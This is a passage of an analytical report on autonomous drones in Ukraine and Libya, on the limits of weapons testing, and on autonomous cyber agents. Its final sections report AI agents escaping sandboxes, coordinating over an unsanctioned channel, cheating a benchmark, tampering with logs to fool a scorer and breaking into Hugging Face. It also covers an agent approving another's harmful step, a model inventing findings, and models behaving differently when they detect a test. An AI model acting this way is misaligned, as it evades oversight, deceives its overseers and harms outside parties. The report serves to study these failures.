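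The evidence in the next case, from Libya, is much weaker than its fame suggests. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had attacked Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops and convoys in 2020. The panel wrote that these forces used remotely piloted aircraft or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. It described the autonomous weapons as programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

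The panel did not report that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, or explain how it knew what mode the drones were in, but many news reports described this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could attack in this way, and its chief executive said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. STM had a commercial interest in the denial, though it had also advertised the drone's machine learning. Nobody has published flight records or video that would show whether an operator chose each target, as STM's account implies, or people chose only the area and the mode, as the panel's account implies.

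The evidence is better for the V2U, a Russian attack drone that drew attention in 2025, because Ukraine has recovered some of them. Ukrainian technicians found none of the parts an operator would need to control the drone, but did find a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. CSIS combines this with accounts from combat that the drones flew where jamming was heavy, selected targets and used visual markings to coordinate in groups. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties.

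The V2U likely selects its own targets, but its lack of a radio doesn't prove this. No one can control a drone without a radio after launch, but it could still be flying to coordinates that a person entered, as many missiles do. The conclusion therefore depends more on the V2U's reported behaviour, which is harder to check than a missing antenna. One source also suggests a narrower role for its computer. In an article about a new Shahed attack drone, UNITED24 Media quoted a Ukrainian source who compared the Shahed's machine vision to the V2U's and said the system served for "terminal targeting", much like the seeker in a missile. If so, a person may have chosen the target, and the software only had to find it again at the end of the flight.

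The reports also seem to conflict on civilian harm. CSIS refers to civilian casualties from the V2U. But *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) reports that Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called a July 2026 strike the first documented case of a Russian drone causing civilian deaths with an autonomous system. Both statements can be true if the V2U only injured people, or if nobody documented the deaths it caused well enough.

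### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test from two years earlier. Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator mode". People chose the area, the time and the mode. After that, according to Kokhanovskyy, the drones searched for targets and attacked with no connection to anyone. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that human-piloted drones later inspected the area, and that the count was "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

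If this happened as described, it clearly counts as full autonomy, since nobody selected a target or could have stopped an attack. It would also be unusual because someone involved in making the weapon admits to it. But the story depends on Kokhanovskyy, who has a reason to exaggerate because he sells drones and wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous attacks in the final stage. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, because its official position is that it does not field such systems.

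The result is also hard to interpret. Ten drones apparently accounted for three targets at most, and no one has explained what the others did. They may have crashed, missed, found nothing or hit something already destroyed. The later flight could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but it could not easily show what had killed the soldiers, because the sector was under constant fire. It also could not show whether any of them had been wounded or trying to surrender when the drone arrived.

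AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial. One academic told New Scientist that the episode suggests keeping a human in the loop works better militarily. That may be right, since three targets for ten drones is not obviously impressive, but Ukraine's ban would explain the lack of a second trial just as well.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

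The best-documented case is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap plywood aircraft with a range of up to 40 kilometres that explodes on its target. An operator controls the ordinary Molniya over a radio link, but according to Euromaidan Press, the new version has only a camera and an onboard computer that navigates, searches for a target and steers the final dive.

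Ukraine had some warning, as its officials say Russia had been testing autonomous drones around Zaporizhzhia since May. *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones* (sUAS News, 2026) reports that interceptor crews shot down the first AI-equipped Molniyas in late June, and names Russia's 50th "Varyag" brigade as the probable operator. On 1 July Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, described a Molniya that had attacked a Ukrainian site without any control antenna. He had already seen the same design in the V2U and called its spread "a bad sign" (InternetUA, *"Це поганий знак"*, 2026). Two days later, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that Russia had begun to use the new version in large numbers.

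On 6 July about six drones flew towards a petrol station in the city, none transmitting a radio signal. One failed to get round a building near the station, hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) describes shrapnel spreading over the area. The explosion killed Oleksii Svirin, 41, Roman Karpii, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who died in hospital.

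Some of the drones in the attack did not explode, and Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters the wreckage of two. The reporters photographed an Nvidia Jetson Orin in each. This small computer for robots and machine vision costs a few hundred dollars. In July TechRadar had noted that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip the Molniya used. The Insider reports that Nvidia has since recognised its product in the photographs. The company said it does not sell the module in Russia, but that resellers offer it widely and it cannot trace every unit.

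The memory of the drone's computer was not encrypted. Ukrainian experts found images of the terrain in it, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course without satellite navigation. They also found code that they said showed which kinds of object its makers had trained it to recognise and attack, reportedly including propane tanks.

Reports differ on how much people had decided before launch. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) says the drone "independently" selected the petrol station, but that text is an AI-generated summary of news coverage. dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia* says the drone flew a programmed route to the area of a petrol station and then chose the exact target. The Insider's account is the most specific. It cites the Ukrainian officers and experts who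 studied the wreckage as saying that operators sent the drone towards one particular station and the software selected a target during the last stretch. Meduza gives a similar account of how the drones work, in which an operator programs the destination and the drone then picks out something there, such as a propane tank.

The evidence favours The Insider's version, which has the clearest link to people who handled the hardware. The stored terrain images also fit this version, since somebody has to plan a route before loading pictures of the ground along it. The images don't prove it, because a route can also lead to a general search area.

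Whether the Molniya was an autonomous weapon depends on what its operators chose. If they picked the station and the software chose only which part of it to hit, the drone would probably be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions, because a person had selected the target. It would then resemble a cruise missile with a good seeker. If operators gave it an area and a type of object to look for, the software selected the target, and the drone was an autonomous weapon like the Harpy. Nobody could have stopped the drone in either case.

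We could better distinguish the two if we knew what the drone would have done had it reached the station and recognised no propane tank. It might have dived on the station anyway or looked for a tank somewhere else. We cannot tell which from the published accounts, but we might be able to from the code if the Ukrainian experts released it.

The drone's software apparently did not target the three people who died, although news coverage mostly treated the strike as a case of a machine choosing to kill. Colonel Serhiy Minayev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, said that machines were now making decisions about strikes. The software was steering the drone towards a propane tank and flew it into a wall, so the deaths are better evidence about its ability to avoid obstacles than about its ability to recognise targets. A pilot with live video might have steered round the building, although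 pilots also crash. If the drone had reached the tanks, the explosion might have killed more people. On the most direct account, someone chose a petrol station in a city as the target before the software made any decisions, and that choice created much of the danger to civilians.

Meduza reported that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were also testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. As of August, Meduza knew of no deaths from those tests.

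### Proving autonomy after the event

After the Patriot shootdowns, investigators could question the crews and examine the system's rules, but an autonomous drone leaves much less evidence. Without a link to an operator, there may be no video or operator's log, according to Small Wars Journal. This makes it harder to check whether an attack was lawful and easier to deny an unlawful one. The drone may have stored camera footage on board, but the warhead's explosion usually destroys it.

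A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone. Recognition software shows that the drone could have selected a target, though operators might not have used that function on a particular flight. To know what the drone did, an investigator would need the mission file, the exact software version and the images it was processing just before the attack. No one has published all three for any of these cases.

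The wreckage is also an unrepresentative sample, because investigators learn most from drones that failed to explode, and a drone with one fault may have others. Beskrestnov found that the AI-equipped Molniya has a separate circuit meant to blow it up when someone opens the top cover. This suggests that its builders wanted to keep the enemy from examining it, although they left its memory unencrypted. The photographs in the New York Times do not show the drone that killed the three civilians, and the summaries do not make clear whether the readable computer came from that drone or from another in the same attack.

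Most of the people who can describe these weapons have something at stake. Manufacturers want to make sales or avoid a scandal. Ukraine has good reason to publicise Russian weapons that kill civilians and to say little about its own. The Ukrainian findings may still be true, and Nvidia's confirmation supports part of them, but the analysis of the code is Ukraine's account of an enemy weapon.

The word "autonomous" is also ambiguous. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine has no formal definition of the term and its military uses "autonomous systems" interchangeably with "unmanned systems". An officer who calls a drone autonomous may therefore mean only that it can hold a course or follow a target a pilot has chosen.

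These cases would not yield an error rate even if every detail were certain, because nobody outside the armies involved knows how many such drones have flown. The closest thing to a count is a statement in sUAS News that Russia typically launches up to ten of the new Molniyas at various times of day. Euromaidan Press gives a similar figure, up to ten a day, but its figure seems to include Molniyas of all kinds. If Russia had launched ten autonomous ones every day in July, the crash at the petrol station would be one fatal accident in 310 flights. If it had launched only 30 that month, the rate would be one in 30. Both rates assume that no other flight killed a civilian, which is also unknown. Deaths in a city attract journalists, but a drone that explodes in an empty field or kills soldiers in a trench may never be reported.

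There is also no good comparison with drones that people fly. Piloted drones also kill civilians in Ukraine, sometimes through pilot error and sometimes deliberately. To find out whether removing the pilot increases or reduces these deaths, researchers would need figures for both kinds of drone on similar missions, with the same definition of a wrongful hit.

The army that launches the drones could collect most of this information by keeping a copy of the mission file and software for every flight, and by fitting some drones with a recorder built to survive the explosion. But that army would also have the most to lose from publishing the records. Outsiders would still depend on its cooperation, or on drones that crash without exploding.

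## Can testing show how an autonomous weapon will behave?

An army can try to measure an autonomous weapon's error rate on a test range instead of waiting for evidence from combat. It knows what every object on the range is, so it can count how often the weapon picks the wrong one. How well that count predicts errors in combat depends on how many tests the army can afford and how closely the range resembles the war.

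### From sensor to strike

A drone might be programmed to attack military trucks. Its camera records an image, a detector marks the regions that might contain a vehicle, and a classifier gives each region a label and a confidence score, such as "military truck, 0.84". *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of recognition from radar images, also divides the task into detection and classification. The software then compares the score with a threshold that people set before launch. If the score is high enough, an engagement rule adds further conditions. For example, the truck may have to be inside a permitted area and score above the threshold in ten consecutive images.

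A higher threshold means fewer wrong strikes and more missed targets. Suppose the software accepts 90% of military trucks and 2% of civilian vehicles as targets at a low threshold, and 60% and 0.2% at a high threshold. The table shows the average result if the area contains 10 military trucks and the army has enough drones to attack everything the software accepts.

| Threshold | Civilian vehicles in the area | Military trucks hit | Civilian vehicles hit | Share of strikes that are wrong |
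|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Low | 1,000 | 9 | 20 | 69% |
| High | 10 | 6 | 0.02 | 0.3% |
| High | 1,000 | 6 | 2 | 25% |

The share of wrong strikes depends on the mix of traffic as much as on the software. A developer can accurately report that 2% of a drone's strikes were wrong in a test with equal numbers of trucks and cars, yet 69% will be wrong when an army uses the same drone over a busy road.

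A strike can also be wrong even when the weapon labels its target correctly. A classifier that looks for trucks has no label for a crew trying to surrender, and the drone that hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia might have passed a recognition test. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the Pentagon's 2012 definition of an "unintended engagement", which covers damage to people or objects that operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Testers who score only the labels will miss much of that damage.

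### Why rare failures need so many tests

Suppose testers have agreed on what counts as a failure and then see none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual approach is to find the failure rate at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time. For large n,

upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean tests,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

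After 300 clean tests, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 1%. An army that then used the weapon 10,000 times could make about 100 wrong strikes, which would still be consistent with its test results. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean tests, which would take more than eight years at ten a day. If one test fails, they need about 47,000 in total. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (2022) gives the exact formula, which requires 299 clean tests for a rate of 1% and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000.

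The weapon's true failure rate may be far below the bound. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. The same study, which is about self-driving cars, presents a way to combine test results with what engineers already believe about a design. This can reduce the number of tests needed, but the result is then only as reliable as those beliefs.

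It is also hard to make tests independent. Three hundred passes over one parked truck on a sunny afternoon are closer to one test than to 300. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) points out that developers may already have tuned a system to pass the tests. If engineers find a fault, fix it and repeat the same tests, a clean second run mostly shows that they fixed that fault.

Supporters of autonomy can fairly reply that soldiers would also fail a standard that requires 30,000 tests, since nobody tests a soldier that many times. But 10,000 copies of a program all have the same faults, whereas soldiers differ from one another.

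### Conditions the tests left out

The bound applies only to the conditions that testers sampled. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a civilian example of distribution shift, in which a car designed for US roads operates in Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layouts are different.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured the effect on radar images, which armies value because radar works at night and in bad weather. A neural network trained to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle was right 90.8% of the time when its training and test images came from the same mix of places. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle in every image and trained the network again. It was still right 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing, so it could often identify the type of vehicle from the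 surrounding ground alone.

This shortcut fails in new settings. A network trained on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, scored 96.8% on further images from those scenes but 22.8% on images from a factory, a city and woodland. With the background blanked out, it scored 30.8%, so a misleading background explains only part of the drop. Accuracy also fell as the radar's viewing angle moved further from those used in training, averaging 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45.

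These figures are not estimates for any real weapon, because forty kinds of car, van and truck are probably harder to tell apart than a tank and a bus, and an army would train on more than two scenes. The 96.8% worries me more, because testers who drew their test images from the same places as the training images would have had no warning of the collapse.

Free software does badly on military footage for a similar reason. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on new footage of soldiers and vehicles in France and Norway (*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*). The best detector scored 29.3% on average precision, which combines misses and false alarms across all thresholds and is 100% for a perfect result. On a stricter version of the score, none reached 10% for small objects filmed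 from the air. The task was easier than a weapon's in one respect, because tanks and cars both counted as "vehicle". However, the scoring was sometimes harsh, because it penalised a detector that found a tank but drew a box that left out the gun barrel. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need military training data, which larger armies have but workshops fitting software to cheap drones may lack.

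In principle the software could detect that conditions have changed and hold its fire, but its own outputs are an unreliable basis for doing so. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that estimates based on a detector's outputs tend to overstate its real performance under distribution shift, when the data it receives differ from its training data. Separate monitoring programs can look for the shift instead, but a warning is of little use once the drone has begun its dive, and *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) notes that evaluations of these programs tend to ignore how long they take.

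### An enemy who looks for the failures

Unlike the weather, an enemy tries to fool a weapon. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, placed printed patterns on or around three cars and filmed them from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. The patterns cut an aerial detector's confidence to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. In tests on digital images, a pattern on the roof cut the detector's average precision from 56% to 6%. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 20%, so some of the drop came from covering part of the car.

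The attackers had an advantage because they had full access to the detector, which was an old model. An enemy would often have to study captured drones or guess how the detector works. Still, *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that camouflaged scale-model vehicles fooled several kinds of detector 66% to 73% of the time.

These experiments made detectors miss vehicles, which protects the target and doesn't directly harm bystanders, but the likely response could endanger civilians. If a truck that normally scores 0.9 now scores 0.5, a commander whose drones keep flying past enemy trucks will be tempted to lower the threshold. The table above shows the effect of a lower threshold on a busy road. Decoys endanger civilians more directly because they can draw an attack to a place the enemy has chosen.

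Deception also undermines the statistics, because the rule of three assumes that failures occur at random at a fixed rate. An enemy who finds one pattern that fools the system will use it on every vehicle, and the failure rate measured on the test range will then be a poor guide to the rate in the field. Testers should hire people to attack the system, but that won't show how often a real enemy will succeed.

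### Swarms

Thorough testing of one drone may not show how fifty will behave together. A group of machines can do something that nobody programmed into any of them, which engineers call emergent behaviour. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that such behaviour could lead a battle-management system to give weapons inaccurate targets.

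For example, each drone in a swarm might accept a target at a lower confidence score if two neighbours have already reported it. The rule is sensible because three views are usually better than one. But if one drone mistakes a bus for a military truck, and a second comes to look from the same angle and makes the same mistake, the rest will accept the bus at a score they would normally reject. Every drone has worked as designed, and a test of any single drone would have found nothing wrong.

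The number of possible situations also grows much faster than anyone can test them. If each of ten drones can be searching, tracking, attacking or returning, the swarm has about a million combinations of states, before counting positions or weather. Even 30,000 tests would cover less than 3% of them. An enemy swarm would add combinations that neither side could test in advance.

In the best-known experiment on emergent behaviour, run by OpenAI in 2019, simulated teams learned hide-and-seek by playing against each other and went through six phases of strategy. Hiders built shelters out of boxes, and seekers used ramps to get in. Later, seekers found they could ride on top of a box and over the walls, which the designers had not known their simulator allowed. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) cites the experiment in support of a treaty.

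This is weaker evidence about weapons than it may seem, because the teams kept learning over a huge number of games, whereas a drone with frozen software can't invent a strategy in flight. Fixed rules can still interact badly, as with the bus, but I know of no public experiment that measures how often this happens in armed swarms. Nobody has published how the ten drones near Bakhmut affected one another.

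### Updates that void earlier tests

Armies at war change their software constantly, partly to keep up with the enemy's jamming and camouflage. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* says that, as a result, capabilities reach the field faster than anyone can objectively assess them. Ordinary hardware has this problem too. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2025 that evaluators could not use hundreds of flight-test hours from prototypes of the T-7A, a crewed training aircraft, because its design had changed so much.

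With machine learning, an update that improves a system in one setting can make it worse in another. Liezenga and colleagues gave their detectors extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities. One version of RT-DETR, the strongest model, improved from 17.5% to 27.1% on images from the air, but its score on images from the ground fell from 26.9% to 18.9%. A model from YOLO, another popular family, fell from 26.7% to 10.6% on the ground images. Ground tests done before the update would have greatly overstated how well these models performed on such images afterwards.

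Strictly, testers must restart their count of failure-free tests whenever the recognition software changes. An army that updated it once a month would need about 1,000 failure-free tests a day to keep supporting a claim of 1 failure in 10,000. This rule is too strict for an update that only changes the radio software, and engineers can isolate critical code from other changes. The rule is about right for a retrained classifier, because nobody can tell by inspecting the new network which of its old answers have changed.

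AI agents may change even without an update. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that stores memories is a different system from one week to the next, without any declared change. They reviewed 240 documented test practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. These include that behaviour is repeatable and that evidence stays current. The problem is fairly urgent because in June 2026 the Pentagon launched an "Agent Network", with a promise of "rigorous testing", to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options.

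### Models that recognise a test

Agents built on language models are also hard to test because they may behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. This concern applies to the larger models that plan, choose evidence or direct other machines. The image classifier in a cheap drone almost certainly can't recognize a test.

Recent models are fairly good at distinguishing tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models records of both and asked which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest.

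Whether models act on this ability is less clear. Alt (2026), in *SayDo*, had six models carry out laboratory and household tasks with a hidden hazard, such as an instruction to mix two bottles that turn out to contain bleach and acid. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, took the dangerous action in 24% of episodes when its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% otherwise. But it may have been more suspicious in tasks where the hazard was more obvious, so the gap doesn't prove that suspicion made it more careful. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which altering a model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour on safety tasks, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026),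 Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models act much the same whether or not they mention a test.

I don't think anyone can currently say how large the problem is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model's outputs mentioned the testing too often for the results to be reliable. If the effect is real, more tests of the same kind won't help, because they would all be biased in the same direction.

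Alt's main result shows a simpler mismatch between test and use. The share of dangerous actions rose from 14% when the models answered questions in a chat to 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm. Three models with downloadable weights accounted for the increase, and three closed models showed no measurable rise. A robot arm in a kitchen is very different from a weapon on a battlefield, but an army that tested one of the downloadable models only by asking it questions would have greatly underestimated how often it took dangerous actions.

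### What limits on use can do

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that black-box AI leads to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". Test engineers' best reply is that an army doesn't need to know how a weapon behaves everywhere, because it can restrict the weapon to conditions in which it knows enough about the weapon's behavior.

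**A bounded area** reduces the number of objects the weapon can misjudge. In the example of the busy road, the low threshold led to 20 wrong strikes among 1,000 civilian vehicles. If the drones may search only a tenth of that area and the traffic is evenly spread, the average falls to 2, although the software still misjudges 2% of the civilian vehicles it meets. A simple program can check the weapon's position and block attacks outside the boundary, and testers can examine such a program far more thoroughly than a neural network. The Pentagon guidebook includes this kind of independent check, called runtime assurance, among its methods. The boundary must also hold when an enemy jams satellite navigation.

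A time limit works in a similar way. Halving the search time roughly halves the number of new vehicles that drive into the area. It also reduces the chance that the commander's information about the area will go out of date, which I think is the greater benefit. A cap on the number of attacks is firmer because it holds no matter what is wrong with the software, though a single strike can kill many people.

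**A narrow target type** is the only one of these limits that improves recognition itself. The Harpy, for example, looks only for radar signals. Narrowing the target type helps less when other things in the area resemble the target. A weapon with a short list of targets may also misidentify unfamiliar objects as something on the list, unless it has a reliable way to reject them. In one of Shaya's experiments, the network was trained on images taken at the test angle for most vehicle types, but not for a few. It identified those few correctly only 9% of the time, and mostly mistook them for a type it had seen at that angle.

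**Simulation** can supply the 30,000 tests, perhaps overnight, and nearly eliminate the statistical uncertainty about how the weapon behaves in the simulated world. Engineers can also run more tests in the conditions where failures are likely and then adjust the estimated failure rate to account for this, although *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) warns that a poor choice of conditions makes the estimate less reliable. Simulation alone does not narrow the gap between the simulated world and the real one. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, the pattern that went around the car reduced the detector's confidence most, but in the field the pattern on the roof generally worked better. A defender who relied only on the digital tests would have prepared for the pattern that was generally less effective in the field.

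**Staged fielding** means starting with a few weapons under close supervision and adding more if they do well. It is the only measure here that tests the weapon against real enemies in real conditions, so it removes the most uncertainty about whether test conditions matched those of war. But it is slow, and the rule of three still applies. If the true failure rate is 1%, the first 300 uses will produce 3 wrong strikes on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. Gathering information this way harms the people near those strikes. The army must also be able to see what each weapon hit, which it often can't if the drone has no communications link.

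Together, these measures can support a modest claim, such as that this version of the software, used over this stretch of open ground for the next twenty minutes, will rarely attack anything except a radar. Similarly, Richard and colleagues find that, for military agents, the documented methods can't support broad claims about how a whole system will behave, but could support narrower ones if the methods mature. They also want test evidence to have an expiry date, so that somebody has to decide again whether to field a system when its evidence expires.

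*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) argues that people can't measure or control systems that change their own operating parameters. I find this persuasive for weapons that keep learning after launch, since they are no longer the systems that were tested, but much less so for weapons with fixed software used in a small area. The Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. Such a rule would have to specify how much unpredictability is too much, and over what area and time.

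All of these methods need people to carry them out and check the results. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that staff cuts in 2025 had reduced the ability of the Pentagon's independent test office to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list. The remaining staff took on more programmes, some outside their expertise. They told the auditors that the cuts make weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

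## What have autonomous cyber agents already done?

The public record on autonomous cyber agents is much more detailed than the one on autonomous weapons, because an AI agent in a computer network leaves a log of nearly every action, usually with the reasoning it wrote down first, while an autonomous drone often destroys most of the evidence of what it did. The cyber record is also skewed, because most of it comes from the companies that build the models, and most of the serious cases of 2026 began as tests.

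### How a cyber agent works

A cyber agent, like the targeting agents that worry Davidovic, is a language model with tools and a goal, such as "find out which of our servers run outdated software". A program called a harness connects the model to the tools. The model reads the goal and a list of its tools, perhaps a command line and a web browser, and writes one action. The harness carries out the action and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and writes the next action, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or reaches its limit on time or computing power.

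No person plans the steps an agent takes toward its goal. If a server doesn't respond, the agent may try again, look for another way in, or skip it. This flexibility makes agents useful, but it also means that knowing an agent's goal reveals little about how it will pursue it.

A harness can pause an agent before every action until a person approves it, but agents usually take too many actions for this to be practical. When agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, in July 2026, they carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder. That is about one every 12 seconds. If each action took a minute to review, five people would have to work at the same time to keep up, or fifteen across three shifts. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, so the reviewers would mostly be reading about failed attempts.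 They would also see only one action at a time, and reading a file can be harmless or part of an attack depending on what came before.

In practice, developers tend to ask for approval only for certain kinds of action, or have a second model do the reviewing.

### DARPA's two contests

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven teams each entered a computer system, and the rules barred people from intervening during play. The systems received programs they had never encountered, looked for flaws in them, repaired their own copies and attacked their rivals' copies. DARPA set the goal, and the systems couldn't do much beyond their instructions because the organisers had built a closed network for them.

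The winner, Mayhem, then entered a contest against human teams and came last. None of the 2016 systems used a language model. Under DARPA's scoring, a system that patched a service lost the use of it for a round, so a hasty patch could lose more points than the flaw would have.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, dropped the attacks and encouraged teams to use language models. Seven systems searched real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. According to DARPA, they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted and produced patches for 11. People again set the goal and did not intervene in the scored round, but the software's maintainers still had to decide whether to accept a patch.

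### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic disclosed the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

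Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each operation. People chose the targets and built the software around the model. They also approved the move from studying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to get further in, and the choice of what data to take. Between these approvals, the model worked alone, at times making several requests a second.

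The 80% to 90% figure measures the share of the labour, and it makes the campaign sound more autonomous than it was. People still decided whom to attack and what to steal, so a human was in the loop for the most consequential actions but not for thousands of smaller ones. The attackers had deceived Claude by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security firm, and it doesn't seem to have gone beyond what they wanted. But it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

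The estimate is hard for outsiders to verify. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published almost none of the technical traces other defenders would need to confirm its account. Claude's true share of the work might also be smaller than estimated, because Anthropic could not observe anything the attackers did without it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Unlike the break-in the spies wanted, the one at Hugging Face was not intended by anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that staff had given agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a given program to retrieve hidden data called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, staff had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. They ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet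 access.

The agents got out through a shared service for installing software. Since May, agents in OpenAI's training runs had used the same service to post messages to each other, although most were supposed to work separately. By early July, the test agents were searching the internet for answers to their tasks, and some inferred that Hugging Face might have them.

OpenAI's technical account reports that over the weekend of 11 July, the agents went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access in several server clusters in under 13 hours. They downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data to public pages. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no tampering with public models or datasets.

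The attack was also pointless. OpenAI (2026) first described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, but later found that most of the agents already had the flag, which they had obtained by cheating. They kept attacking for days because they had read public material about ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned channel, and that some tried to tamper with logs to get their cheating past the scorer.

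OpenAI gives two main reasons for this persistence. Training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating, and the test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

An agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems wrote that it "should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent working on the same kind of task then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A pause for approval is supposed to bring in a person's judgment, but here the approval came from another agent.

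OpenAI staff had chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted them to suspicious activity, which they traced to an ExploitGym run using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents overloaded the shared service and it went down. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet a day later. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, after another alert, and linked them to the break-in the next day.

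OpenAI took about three weeks from the June alert to stop the agents. Its staff were on the loop and could have switched the agents off at any time, but they didn't understand what they were seeing. An internal team had noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not realize how significant these were.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the two outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the decision in June to let the run continue.

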